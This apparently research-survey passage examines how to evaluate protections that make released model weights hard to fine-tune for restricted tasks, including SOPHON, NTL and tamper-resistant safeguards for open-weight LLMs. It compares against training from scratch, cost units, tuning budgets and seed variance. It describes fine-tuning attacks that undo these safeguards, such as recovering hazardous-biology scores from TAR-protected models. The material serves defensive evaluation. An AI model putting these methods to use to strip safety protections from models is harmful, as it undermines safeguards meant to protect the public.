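Even if a protected model misses the target on all five seeds, fine-tuning could still have a substantial chance of success. If each run had a 45% chance of reaching the target, all five would still miss about one time in 20, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. Five misses are therefore enough to show that the protection usually holds, but an adversary may need only one successful run.

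### What to count as cost

The examples so far measure training in epochs. If both runs use the same network, batch size and trainable layers, the choice between epochs, steps and arithmetic operations doesn't matter, because they all grow in proportion. If the runs differ in any of these respects, the choice of unit can change which one appears to need less training.

In SOPHON's tests of batch size, training from scratch reached 46.2% after 1,000 steps with a batch size of 50 and 46.9% with a batch size of 250. The two runs were about equally efficient when measured in steps. But the first processed 50,000 pictures and the second 250,000, so the second took five times as many epochs and arithmetic operations. The gap in GPU hours would probably be smaller, because graphics processors handle large batches more efficiently. An experimenter who fine-tuned a protected model with batches of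 250 and trained from scratch with batches of 50 could therefore report equal amounts of training or a fivefold difference from the same pair of runs, depending on whether they counted steps or epochs.

Steps also take less computation when the adversary trains only part of the network. In a full training step, the program computes the output and then works backwards through every layer to find the gradients. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as computing the output. Someone who trains only a new last layer can skip nearly all of the backward pass. They can also compute the features of every picture once and store them, so that each later step takes very little computation. Counting these steps as full ones would greatly overstate how much computation the adversary used. GPU hours would reflect the saving, but they depend on the hardware and on how efficient the code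 is, so they are hard to compare between laboratories.

Counting tuning trials shifts the comparison in the developer's favor. All five scratch runs in SOPHON's optimizer test finished between 62.2% and 64.4%, so an adversary starting from random weights could pick any of the five optimizers and do about equally well. An adversary starting from the protected weights might have to try all five for 50 epochs each, or 250 epochs in total, to find the best one. Counting only the best run would leave out 200 of those epochs.

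However, the search for working settings has to happen only once. If the first adversary publishes those settings, everyone after them needs only a single run. It is worth reporting both the compute used for the first success, including the search, and the compute needed to repeat it, because a protection could greatly increase the first while barely changing the second.

### Measuring over different amounts of data

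Ding, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Non-transferable Pruning*, turned the data measure into a score for a whole learning curve. Their protection sets selected weights of a classifier to zero and adjusts the rest, so that the network keeps its accuracy on the original task but blurs the differences between the classes of the restricted one. To test it, they fine-tune the protected network on restricted datasets of different sizes, train a network from scratch on the same datasets, and plot both accuracies against the number of examples on a logarithmic axis. The score is the area between the curves, which they call SLC-AUC, for area under the sample-wise learning curve:

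$$\text{SLC-AUC} = \int \big(A_{\text{fine-tuned}}(n) - A_{\text{scratch}}(n)\big)\; d(\log n)$$

A positive area means that the pre-trained network helps the adversary, and a negative one means that the adversary does better without it, so the score includes the comparison that the claim requires. Because the axis is logarithmic, going from 100 to 1,000 examples counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This gives adversaries with little data more weight than a linear axis would.

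Ding and colleagues report an average area of −0.54 for pruning. Their main test used a VGG network and five digit datasets, pairing each dataset as the original task with each of the others as the restricted task, for 20 pairs in total. Pruning had negative areas for 16 pairs and averaged −0.40 across all 20, so the −0.54 presumably includes other tests, such as those on a ResNet. Two older non-transferable methods had positive areas for every pair, averaging about 1.0 and 1.3.

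For two of the exceptions, the area was clearly positive, at 0.50 and 0.51. Both pairs combined photographed house numbers with computer-generated digits, one in each direction. Ding and colleagues explain that the two sets resemble each other, which makes it hard to keep knowledge of one from helping with the other. But an adversary will look for a network pre-trained on a task that resembles the restricted one, because that is where pre-training helps most. These are therefore the cases a developer should worry about, but an average over 20 pairs gives them little weight.

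The size of the score is also hard to interpret, because the definition fixes neither the base of the logarithm nor the range of examples. Suppose the experiment runs from 100 to 10,000 examples. With base-10 logarithms, the axis is 2 units long, and an area of −0.54 means that fine-tuning falls short of training from scratch by 27 percentage points on average. With natural logarithms, the axis is 4.6 units long, and the same area means about 12 points. Dividing the area by the length of the axis would solve this problem by giving the average gap in accuracy.

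Even that average could mislead if the curves cross. A protected model might give an adversary 10 points more than training from scratch with 100 examples and 30 points less with 10,000. The area would probably be negative, yet someone with 100 examples would be better off using the protected model. Henderson and colleagues' average over $n$ has the same weakness, and publishing the two curves alongside the score would address it in both cases.

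A more serious problem is that the runs were too short. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned every model for 30 epochs with a batch size of 256. In one test the adversary had a tenth of USPS, a set of about 7,300 scanned digits, which makes three steps per epoch, or 90 in total. SOPHON's protected model stayed at 10% accuracy for its first 2,500 steps with Adam, then climbed to 50.2% by step 5,000. A 90-step test would have missed that recovery, and Sarker and colleagues warn that adversaries in practice run thousands of steps. An adversary with few pictures can still train on them for as long as they like, so a fair measure of how much data they need has to allow enough steps at every dataset size.

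### Scores that leave out training from scratch

The similarity gap ratio leaves out the scratch run, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage of pre-training the protection removes. Suppose the unprotected model's pictures have a similarity of 0.60 to an artist's work after fine-tuning, and the protected model's pictures 0.45. The ratio is (0.60 − 0.45)/0.60, or 25%, regardless of how well a generator trained from scratch does. If that generator reaches 0.50, the protection has removed the entire advantage of pre-training. If it reaches only 0.20, the adversary keeps 0.25 of the original 0.40 advantage, or more than 60%.

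The ratio also depends on where the similarity scale starts. If two unrelated pictures have a similarity of 0.5 on some scale, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 counts as 12.5%, even though a third of the similarity above that baseline has gone. Zheng and Yeh computed the ratio with three standard similarity scores, and for imitations of the painter Thomas Kinkade, the same experiment gave 9.4%, 18.5% and 39.6%.

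The sign of the ratio, at least, shows which model learned better. When Zheng and Yeh used DreamBooth, a method for teaching a generator a specific object from a few photographs, the ratio for a chair was −8.6% on one similarity score and −14.7% on another, which means the protected model had learned the chair better than the unprotected one.

They also propose a relative version of the ratio, meant to show whether a protection spares other concepts. It compares the protected model's pictures with the unprotected model's, once for other concepts and once for the restricted one, and is positive if the protection changed the restricted concept more. For the same chair it was positive on both scores, at 6.6% and 17.7%. The protection had changed the pictures of the chair more than those of other objects, but in the adversary's favor. The relative ratio measures how selective a protection is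 and does not measure the cost of adaptation.

Selectivity also dominates the relative immunization ratio of Zheng and colleagues, which they calculate from the curvature of the loss without fine-tuning anything. Let $\kappa_R$ be the condition number for a linear probe on the restricted task and $\kappa_O$ the condition number for one on the original task. Then

$$\text{RIR} = \frac{\kappa_R(\text{protected})\,/\,\kappa_R(\text{reference})}{\kappa_O(\text{protected})\,/\,\kappa_O(\text{reference})}$$

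The numerator is how many times larger the protection makes the condition number for the restricted task, and the denominator is the same for the original task. Zheng and colleagues consider a protection successful if the ratio is much greater than 1. They tested four methods on a table of house data, with the sale price standing in for the restricted task and the size of the lot for the original one:

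| Method | Restricted task | Original task | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsen the restricted task only | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 |
| IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Optimize the condition numbers directly | 1.5 | 0.016 | 92.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues' method | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356.2 |

The first method increased the restricted task's condition number the most but got the lowest score, because it damaged the original task almost as much. Direct optimization scored 92.6 even though it made the restricted task's condition number only 1.5 times as large. Nearly all of its score came from making the original task easier. The first column of numbers, not the last, shows how much harder the adversary's job has become.

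The reference also changes between experiments. Zheng and colleagues use the raw input as the reference for linear models, as in their definition of immunization, but use the unprotected model for deep networks. The score for deep networks therefore doesn't include a comparison with an adversary who starts without pre-training. When they protected a ResNet-18 against classifying car models, the condition number for the restricted task became 2.4 times as large as in the unprotected network. For a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, it became 7.9 times as large.

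Nguyen and colleagues argued that a large condition number doesn't guarantee slow training, so these figures don't establish that a linear probe takes 2.4 or 7.9 times as long to train. The ratio also covers only an adversary who trains the last layer. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes on the car pictures, and their method slowed learning more than the other protections did. All those probes used pre-trained features, so the experiment doesn't compare adapting a protected model with training a whole network from scratch.

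*Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* argues that a protection based on condition numbers may not last once fine-tuning begins. It proposes a score called Relative Fine-Tuning Deviation to measure how well a protection holds up, and reports that its method beats those that only change the curvature. This fills a gap, because the relative immunization ratio describes the network only before fine-tuning starts. But ranking protections against each other doesn't show how any of them compares with training from scratch. For example, a method that leaves the adversary a 10-point advantage over training from scratch ranks above one that leaves 15 points, but under both the adversary is still better off using the released weights.

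## What makes a training-from-scratch run a fair baseline?

The result of a comparison with training from scratch depends on how well the experimenter trained the scratch network. In SOPHON's test of learning rates, the same network with random weights, trained for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, finished anywhere between 39.7% and 62.8% accuracy. The final accuracies for all three starting points were:

| Learning rate | Random weights | Unprotected | Protected |
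|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 39.7 | 63.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.00001 | 43.5 | 74.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.0001 | 54.9 | 84.8 | 8.9 |
| 0.001 | 58.7 | 87.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 62.8 | 41.9 | 39.2 |

A badly trained scratch network makes training from scratch look too hard, so the protected model seems easier to adapt by comparison and its protection looks weaker than it is. Giving the scratch run more data or more tuning than the protected run makes the protection look too strong.

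Even when every run uses the same settings, poor settings can bias the comparison by making a protection look stronger than it is. A learning rate of 0.0001 suits the unprotected model, which comes within 2.4 points of its best score, but the scratch run scores 8 points below its best and the protected model stays near 9%. At that rate the protected model trails training from scratch by 46 points, compared with 24 points at 0.01.

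### What to match and what to leave free

Fine-tuning and training from scratch should use the same restricted images for training and the same separate images for testing. The experimenter should measure effort the same way for both and allow each the same number of attempts at finding good settings, as in Henderson and colleagues' data measure.

Within that budget, each run should have its own learning rate, schedule (how the learning rate changes during training), data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as flips and crops) and length. Large early steps do little harm when training from scratch, because random weights contain nothing worth preserving. *Rethinking the hyperparameters for finetuning* reports that fine-tuning usually uses a smaller learning rate and a shorter schedule to avoid destroying what the network has learned, but that the customary values are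 not necessarily the best for a new task. *Overtrained language models are harder to finetune* (2025) reports that very long pre-training can make language models worse after fine-tuning, and links this to their growing sensitivity to changes in the weights.

SOPHON's figures fit this account. The best of the five learning rates was 0.001 for the unprotected model and 0.01 for the model trained from random weights. At 0.01, the unprotected model was still at 10% after ten epochs on every seed.

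Some training settings work only with pre-trained weights. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained networks to find objects in photographs, with and without pre-training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled pictures. These networks usually use batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network using averages over the current batch. Object detectors process large pictures in small batches, so these averages are unreliable. Fine-tuning can avoid the problem by freezing the averages from pre-training, but a network with random weights has none to freeze. He and colleagues therefore gave both networks a form of normalization that works with small batches. With the usual setup, training from scratch would have looked difficult for a reason unrelated to what a network learns in pre-training.

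The shared test set also has to resemble the adversary's intended use. *Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation* (2019) trained networks to locate body parts in pictures of horses. Given enough data, a search for good training schedules, and six times as much training, networks that started from random weights closely matched pre-trained ones on horses in the training set. They did worse on other horses, and longer training didn't help. Testing only on familiar horses would have suggested that pre-training does nothing except speed up training.

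### How long random weights need to train

The best-known evidence on training length comes from He and colleagues' object detectors. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding objects without raising false alarms, for one of their networks:

| Training steps | Random weights | Pre-trained | Pre-training advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 3.5 |
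| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 1.3 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 0.3 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 0.2 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | −0.2 |

With 180,000 training steps, a normal length for fine-tuning, pre-training seems to produce a better detector than training from scratch. With three times as many steps, the advantage disappears. Kaiming He and colleagues warn that "controlled" comparisons with a short schedule can hide how well training from scratch can do.

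Each row of the table is a separate pair of runs with a complete schedule. He and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold 60,000 steps before the end and again 20,000 steps before the end, and accuracy jumps at each cut. Halfway through the longest run, neither cut has happened, so accuracy is lower than a run planned for that length would reach. Using one long learning curve to estimate the compute needed to reach a target accuracy will therefore give too high a figure if the schedule cuts the learning rate only near the end. Several runs of different lengths, each with a complete schedule, give a better estimate.

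Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared the speed of fine-tuning and training from scratch on 12 classification datasets, including CIFAR-10. They tuned the settings for each method and counted the training needed to reach 90% of the best odds of a correct answer. This target is demanding. If the best accuracy is 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1, the model must reach 94.5%. Fine-tuning took 26 epochs on average and training from scratch took 444, about 17 times as many. On two datasets, of car models and aircraft, the final accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, but fine-tuning reached that level in about a tenth of the steps or fewer.

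A very large dataset doesn't remove the head start either, but it does make the advantage temporary. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), a classifier trained on 300 million images did better for the first 15 million steps when it started from ImageNet weights than when it started from random weights on the same schedule. After that, the two performed equally well.

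With few examples, however, longer training isn't enough for a network trained from scratch to catch up. With 10,000 training pictures, He and colleagues got nearly equal scores, 26.0 with pre-training and 25.9 without. With 1,000 pictures, the scores were 9.9 and 3.5. They had tuned the settings for the pre-trained network, so they ran a separate search for the scratch network, which raised its score to 5.4. Tuning closed less than a third of the gap, and the rest looks like a real benefit of pre-training.

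The same experiments give a rough estimate of how much data pre-training is worth. A pre-trained detector with 1,000 pictures (9.9) did slightly better than a scratch detector with 3,500 (9.3), so pre-training was worth at least 2,500 extra pictures at that level. At 10,000 pictures it made almost no difference. An adversary may find this estimate more useful than a difference in accuracy, because it is the number of extra examples they would have to collect if they trained from scratch.

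These studies date from 2017 to 2019 and used convolutional networks, so the factor of 17 may not hold for a modern image generator. But they show that 20 epochs, the length of SOPHON's scratch runs, can be far too short.

Kaiming He and colleagues also argue that longer training from scratch is fair because pre-training is itself training. Counting repeats, a pre-trained detector has processed about 128 million ImageNet images before it trains on 2.8 million detection images, while the longest scratch run processed about 8.5 million images in total. This is a good reason to let the scratch run continue until it stops improving. However, a test of a protection should count each run's compute only from when the adversary starts training, because the developer has already done the pre-training and the adversary downloads the result for free.

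### How many attempts each run gets

An experimenter who tries 50 settings for one starting point and one for the other is partly measuring their own diligence. Reporting the expected result for each size of tuning budget makes this visible. Suppose the experimenter has tested $m$ settings, with scores $s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_m$. If an adversary tries $k$ of them at random and keeps the best, the expected score is

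$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } k] = \sum_{i=k}^{m} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{m}{k}}\, s_i$$

The fraction is the probability that setting $i$ is the best of the $k$ chosen. For SOPHON's five learning rates, the formula gives:

| Rates tried | Random weights | Unprotected | Protected | Protected minus scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.9 | 70.2 | 12.0 | −39.9 |
| 2 | 58.1 | 81.4 | 20.6 | −37.5 |
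| 3 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 27.4 | −33.4 |
| 5 | 62.8 | 87.2 | 39.2 | −23.6 |

Tuning helps the protected model most, so the protection looks strongest when nobody tunes anything. The protected model still trails in every row, although five learning rates with one optimizer are a small search. The adversary should choose the best setting on a validation set of labeled pictures kept apart from the training and test data, as Kornblith and colleagues did. This table uses test accuracy to choose because no other figures are available, which makes the results in all three columns slightly too high.

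*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) tests how well "locked" language models resist fine-tuning. On a task of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, it tunes the learning rate separately for each model and counts the fewest steps needed to reach 90% accuracy. The ordinary and locked models needed 185 and 191 steps at the smallest size, 29 each at the middle size, and 174 and 164 at the largest. So on this task, locking hardly slowed an adversary who had found the right learning rate.

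*Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes another protection for language models, reports only one learning rate for its resistance tests. It compares its protected model with the unprotected one and with rival protections, but not with a model trained from scratch.

Tuning can't fix a baseline if the training software is faulty. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced a weak baseline in many recent papers to two software bugs, one of them in an optimizer of the training library DeepSpeed. Those papers had reported that newer methods for training language models beat the standard one, but the standard method did better once the bugs were fixed. A simple precaution is to check that the from-scratch run reaches the accuracy that other researchers get with the same network and data.

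### Which settings SOPHON's scratch runs used

SOPHON's main comparison puts training from scratch at 62.7% on CIFAR-10. Deng and colleagues give 0.0001 as their default learning rate for fine-tuning, but at that rate their own learning-rate test has the scratch run at 54.9%. The accuracies at each checkpoint suggest an explanation:

| Scratch run | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 15 epochs | 20 epochs |
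|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 49.1 | 59.5 | 60.6 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| Learning-rate test, 0.01 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 60.5 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| Learning-rate test, 0.0001 | 39.2 | 48.2 | 52.3 | 54.0 | 54.9 |

The main from-scratch run stays within about a point of the 0.01 run throughout. The unprotected model in the main comparison can't have used 0.01, because it had reached 82.4% after ten epochs, while the one in the learning-rate test was still at 10% with that rate. Most likely, the scratch run used 0.01 and the fine-tuning runs used 0.0001. This inference from the numbers can't be checked against the README that Deng and colleagues published with their code, which gives no learning rate for any of these runs.

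Using two learning rates would be good practice and wouldn't contradict the stated default, which is for fine-tuning. But it would mean that the scratch run had the best of the five rates and the protected model did not. In the main comparison, the protected model is 47.5 points behind training from scratch. When each uses its best rate of the five, the gap is 23.6 points, which still favors the protection but is about half as large.

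The scratch baseline also changes between experiments. In the batch-size test, the scratch run with the default batch size of 200 has the same accuracy at every checkpoint as the run above with a learning rate of 0.0001, ending at 54.9%. In the optimizer test, the scratch run with Momentum ends at 62.2%, so it probably used a learning rate of 0.01. The 7-point difference between these baselines apparently comes from the learning rate alone.

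The amount of data is also uncertain. The main comparison's step count implies 50,000 pictures per epoch, twice as many as Deng and colleagues say they gave the adversary. The runs in the batch-size test range from 20,000 steps with batches of 50 to 4,000 steps with batches of 250, and both also come to 50,000 pictures per epoch, so the discrepancy is not a slip in one number.

If each "epoch" was two passes through the adversary's half, the comparison is sound and only the label is wrong. If every run used all 50,000 pictures, the runs still match each other, but half of the adversary's pictures are ones the developer used to build the protection. A protection probably works better on those pictures, so this would make it look stronger than it is. The most damaging mismatch would be a scratch run on the full set and a protected run on half of it, since the extra data would make training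 from scratch look easier. The published step counts are the same for the baselines and the protected model, so they give no sign of this mismatch.

The README seems to swap the two baseline commands for the image generator. The command listed for the pre-trained baseline selects an option called "scratch", and the command for training from scratch selects "pretrained". The published results look right, since the run labeled as pre-trained has the lower loss throughout. Anyone repeating the experiment can check which weights they loaded by measuring the loss before training, which should be about 0.48 for the pre-trained generator and much higher for random weights.

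### How far the scratch runs fall short of strong recipes

CIFAR-10 is one of the most heavily studied datasets in machine learning, so SOPHON's baseline can be compared with many other results. According to *cifar10-airbench*, a collection of fast training scripts, standard training from scratch brings a ResNet-18 to 96.0% accuracy in seven minutes. The collection's main scripts are designed to reach 94% in much less time. SOPHON's ResNet-18, trained from scratch for 20 epochs, reached 72.1%, making about seven times as many errors as the 96.0% model.

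Training on half the data and small changes to the network may each explain part of the difference. Training length and augmentation probably explain much of the rest, since Deng and colleagues trained for only 20 epochs and mention no augmentation when describing the runs.

A stronger baseline would help SOPHON's central claim in one way. The protected CAFormer eventually reached 78.8% with Adadelta, which beat the CAFormer trained from scratch but is 17 points below a baseline of 96%. Against that stronger baseline, the adversary gains nothing by downloading the protected model.

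But the unprotected CAFormer also falls short of 96%, never exceeding 90.1% in SOPHON's published tests on CIFAR-10. Someone with the full training set and seven minutes would have little use for either the protected or the unprotected model, so blocking the task on the released model would hardly inconvenience them. The 22-point advantage from pre-training in the main comparison therefore applies to people who train briefly with SOPHON's settings.

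The adversary who fine-tunes should also be able to use the stronger recipe. Augmentation, a better schedule and longer training might raise the unprotected model well above 90%, but they might also raise the protected model from the 10% or so where it is stuck. Improving only the scratch run would replace a bias against the protection with a bias in its favor.

### The same architecture or the best one

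SOPHON's scratch runs use the same network design as the protected model, which isolates the effect of the weights. If the protected model learns faster than the same network with random weights, the released weights still contain something useful for the restricted task. Someone studying how a protection works needs this comparison.

An adversary who only wants a working classifier can choose any network design. In SOPHON's tests, VGG, the smallest network, performed best when trained from scratch. It reached 78.8% accuracy in 20 epochs, the same as the protected CAFormer after 50 epochs of fine-tuning with Adadelta. Fine-tuning the protected CAFormer therefore beat training CAFormer from scratch, but it only matched training VGG from scratch, while using a larger network and two and a half times as many epochs.

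A network's architecture can be valuable even without its weights. Kornblith and colleagues trained 16 architectures from scratch and found that the ones that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on other large datasets, with a correlation of 0.86. For datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples, the correlation was only 0.29 and not statistically significant. A developer who publishes a better architecture therefore helps the adversary, and no change to the weights can undo that help. A scratch run with the same architecture leaves this help out of the comparison because fine-tuning and training from scratch both benefit from it.

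Training a full-size image generator from scratch can be too expensive, in which case researchers need another baseline. *DETER* (2026), which works with language models and medical knowledge, uses a model of the same size pre-trained on data filtered to remove medical text. It measures how much medical text each model needs in fine-tuning to match an ordinary model's loss on such text, then divides the protected model's amount by the filtered model's. A ratio of 1 means that the protected model is as hard to adapt to medicine as the filtered one.

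It is easier for a protection to match the filtered model than to match random weights. The filtered model has already learned English and much else, so it should learn medicine far faster than a randomly initialized network. Likewise, a protected image generator that matched a filtered one could have lost everything it had learned about an artist and still save the adversary most of the training needed to generate images at all.

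## How hard must an evaluator try to fine-tune the protected model?

A failed attempt to fine-tune a protected model does not show that other attempts would fail. If an evaluator gives up after 50 epochs, the fastest method might take 500, or it might take 5 with a different learning rate. If an evaluator reaches the target level in 30 epochs, the fastest method takes 30 or fewer. Tests can therefore set an upper limit on the training needed to adapt the model, but a lower limit would require a mathematical argument covering every possible attempt.

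The claim that adapting a protected model takes as many resources as training from scratch is a claim about the minimum needed. One successful adaptation that uses fewer resources than the best known scratch run would refute it. Failed attempts can't prove the claim, but they make it more credible the harder the evaluator tried. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which is about language models, compares such claims with the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Evaluators of a protected model can likewise state the settings, data and compute they tried.

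### Fifty trials on a small language model

The field's first experiment is still a good example of serious effort. Henderson and colleagues used a collection of professional biographies to protect BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The original task was to identify a person's profession, and the restricted task was to identify their gender, with all pronouns neutralized.

Henderson and colleagues made their simulated adversary stronger than SOPHON's in one respect. They trained its learning rate and last layer to make the simulated attack succeed, while SOPHON picks the learning rate at random. In a two-class task, a protection could produce a high loss by making the network name the wrong gender every time, but anyone could then recover the right answer by swapping the labels. To close this loophole, their simulated adversary readjusts the network's outputs as well as possible before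 the program computes the loss.

A search program tested the protected model by trying 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of steps and frozen layers, choosing each new combination based on the results so far. A run could last up to 1,000 steps, although simulating 16 steps had been enough to build the protection. The search ran six times with different random seeds and different samples of biographies, for a total of 300 fine-tuning runs per training set size. The adversary could also choose settings using the full evaluation set, which someone with few examples wouldn't have.

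After this search, the protected model did almost exactly as well as a model trained from random weights at every training set size. An older technique, which removes information about gender without simulating any fine-tuning, made no visible difference after the same search. This second result is a useful control because it shows that the search could defeat a weak protection.

If an evaluator tries 50 settings at random and all of them fail, the evaluator can be roughly 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the settings in the search range would work, since $1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$. After a single failed trial, the upper bound would be 95%. Even 50 failures provide no evidence about settings outside the range.

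The experiment also covered only one pair of tasks and one miniature network, and the adversary's biographies came from the same collection as the developer's. Henderson and colleagues left larger models, related datasets and other fine-tuning methods, such as adapters, to future work.

### Settings that the developer has not used

A protection built by simulating attacks can overfit to them, so that it works against those attacks but not others. Testing with the simulated settings can't reveal this.

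SOPHON's tests of learning rate and batch size have this problem. Deng and colleagues tested the protected model with the same five batch sizes they had used in the simulated attacks. They also tested five learning rates, four of which they had used in those attacks. The fifth, 0.000005, was between two they had used.

Other parts of SOPHON's evaluation went beyond the simulation. The adversary had separate pictures, and four of the five tested optimizers had not been used to build the protection. However, the three tests each varied only one setting, so together they covered at most 15 of the 125 possible combinations of five optimizers, five learning rates and five batch sizes. The best learning rate usually depends on the optimizer and the batch size. A search like Henderson and colleagues', which varies the settings together, can find settings that work only in combination.

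Evaluators can hold out fine-tuning settings just as researchers already hold out test images. The evaluator reserves some datasets, optimizers, learning rates and fine-tuning methods, which the developer may not use to build the protection or to choose between versions of it. The evaluator runs the reserved tests only after the developer has fixed the weights. These tests could reveal the weakness that Li and colleagues found in four immunization methods, whose protection fell greatly, sometimes to nothing, when fine-tuning departed from the simulated setting.

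A developer can also overfit a protection by tuning it against a known attack. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *TAMPERBENCH*, a benchmark for language models. They searched for the protection settings that best resisted a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. For one combination of protection and model, this lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had searched again for the best attack settings after choosing the protection settings, so the improvement was real for attacks of that strength. But every protected model in the experiment still scored at least 0.82 after a full-strength attack, so reporting only the weak attack would have made the protection look much more effective than it was.

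It also helps if someone other than the developer runs the test. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Stephen Casper and colleagues observed that papers proposing protections for language models often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When outsiders tested such protections, the best resisted only several hundred steps.

### Trying different kinds of fine-tuning

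Even a long search over learning rates can fail if the evaluator chooses an unsuitable fine-tuning method. The benchmark by Hong and colleagues shows how much the choice of method can matter for image classifiers. Their software supports nine dataset groups, five network families and 15 attacks, for more than 40,000 possible experiments. But the attack results they published all come from one network design and one pair of datasets, CIFAR and STL.

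They tested five non-transferable learning methods. Only SOPHON simulates fine-tuning, so there was little reason to expect the other four to resist it. The table gives percent accuracy on the restricted task. Its last column is the best result from six methods that use restricted pictures without their labels.

| Protection | Before the attack | All layers, new last layer | All layers, same last layer | Best without labels |
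|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9 | 37.8 | 17.6 | 52.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 15.9 | 8.8 | 63.8 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 10.4 | 53.3 | 42.1 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 68.5 | 72.9 | 56.7 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 43.6 |

No single fine-tuning recipe was the best attack on every protection. An evaluator who always replaced the last layer would have concluded that H-NTL keeps the network at chance level, but keeping the old last layer raised the network's accuracy to 53.3%. Against the original NTL method, a new last layer worked better.

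The row for CUTI-domain is an even clearer example. Fine-tuning with labeled pictures reached at most 15.9%, while another method reached 63.8% without labels. Labels can't put an adversary at a disadvantage, because the adversary can ignore them. The 15.9% therefore came from a failed attempt at fine-tuning and is little evidence of how much the protected network could still learn.

An attack designed for a particular family of protections can do even better. Hong and colleagues also tried to restore the restricted task using only pictures from the original task. Against CUTI-domain, four standard ways of fine-tuning reached at most 10.9%, while a method designed to undo non-transferable learning reached 61.0%. A count of trials doesn't include the thought that went into designing that method. Qi and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness needs to be tested with attacks designed for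 the specific protection, and this result supports their argument.

Even these figures probably understate what an adversary could do, because Hong and colleagues describe tuning each protection's settings but not the adversary's learning rate.

### How long to keep training

An adversary can always train for longer, so the test's result should not depend on the length of the simulated attack. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) borrows a check from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues advised researchers in that field to plot an attack's success against the number of iterations and confirm that doubling the number doesn't make the attack more successful. They observed that few realistic adversaries could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

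SOPHON's results on CIFAR-10 fail this check for three of the five optimizers. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the protected model's accuracy over five seeds.

| Optimizer | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10.2 ± 0.7 | 10.6 ± 0.8 | – |
| Nesterov | 10.1 ± 0.7 | 10.4 ± 0.9 | – |
| Adagrad | 9.9 ± 0.1 | 22.2 ± 12.7 | 49.8 ± 32.4 |
| Adadelta | 17.6 ± 1.0 | 56.4 ± 2.1 | 78.8 ± 0.6 |
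| Adam | 10.0 ± 0.0 | 50.2 ± 4.0 | 75.6 ± 1.6 |

Deng and colleagues rightly extended those three runs after noticing the upward trend, but they didn't extend the runs with Momentum and Nesterov, which were still flat after 20 epochs. A flat curve is weak evidence that a run will stay flat, since Adam's curve was just as flat after 10 epochs. For Momentum, the small-batch test is better evidence, because the protected model stayed at about 10% for 20,000 steps.

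Zloczower and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They put six protections on four models and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for 72 runs of 3,375 steps. They attacked the unprotected models in the same way, and measured harmfulness at 21 points during each run. In all 72 runs, the protected model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

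The count of 72 out of 72 includes an increase of only 0.022, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The comparison with unprotected models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six protected models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected model ended at 0.528. One protection did hold on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. However, that protection had also made the model considerably less capable, and Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether the protection would survive a longer attack.

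Measuring throughout the run also shows when a protection fails. *TamperTest*, another framework for language models, monitors the model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

### How many seeds to run

Two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different results. Qi and colleagues re-examined two protections for language models, using the original researchers' released weights and code, and showed that changing the seed alone can overturn a published result.

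Representation noising pushes the network's internal response to harmful text towards random noise. The original code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every run with the same settings gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

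The other was TAR, which simulates fine-tuning much as SOPHON does. Its paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), called it the first method to withstand "the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider." Qi and colleagues repeated three of that paper's attacks, measuring success with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Before the attacks, the protected model scored about 25%, which is chance level. The paper had reported no recovery for two of the attacks and a score of about 45% for the third. In the new runs, the best of five seeds scored above 60% on each attack, close to the unprotected model's score.

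For both protections, the originally reported figures fell within the range of the new runs. The original measurements were correct, but a single result from such a wide range can't show how well a protection works. *Representation Noising* (2024) acknowledges this problem in an appendix, which reports that the protection lasted three epochs with one seed but failed within one epoch with another at the same learning rate. The main paper omits averages over seeds because the results were so sensitive.

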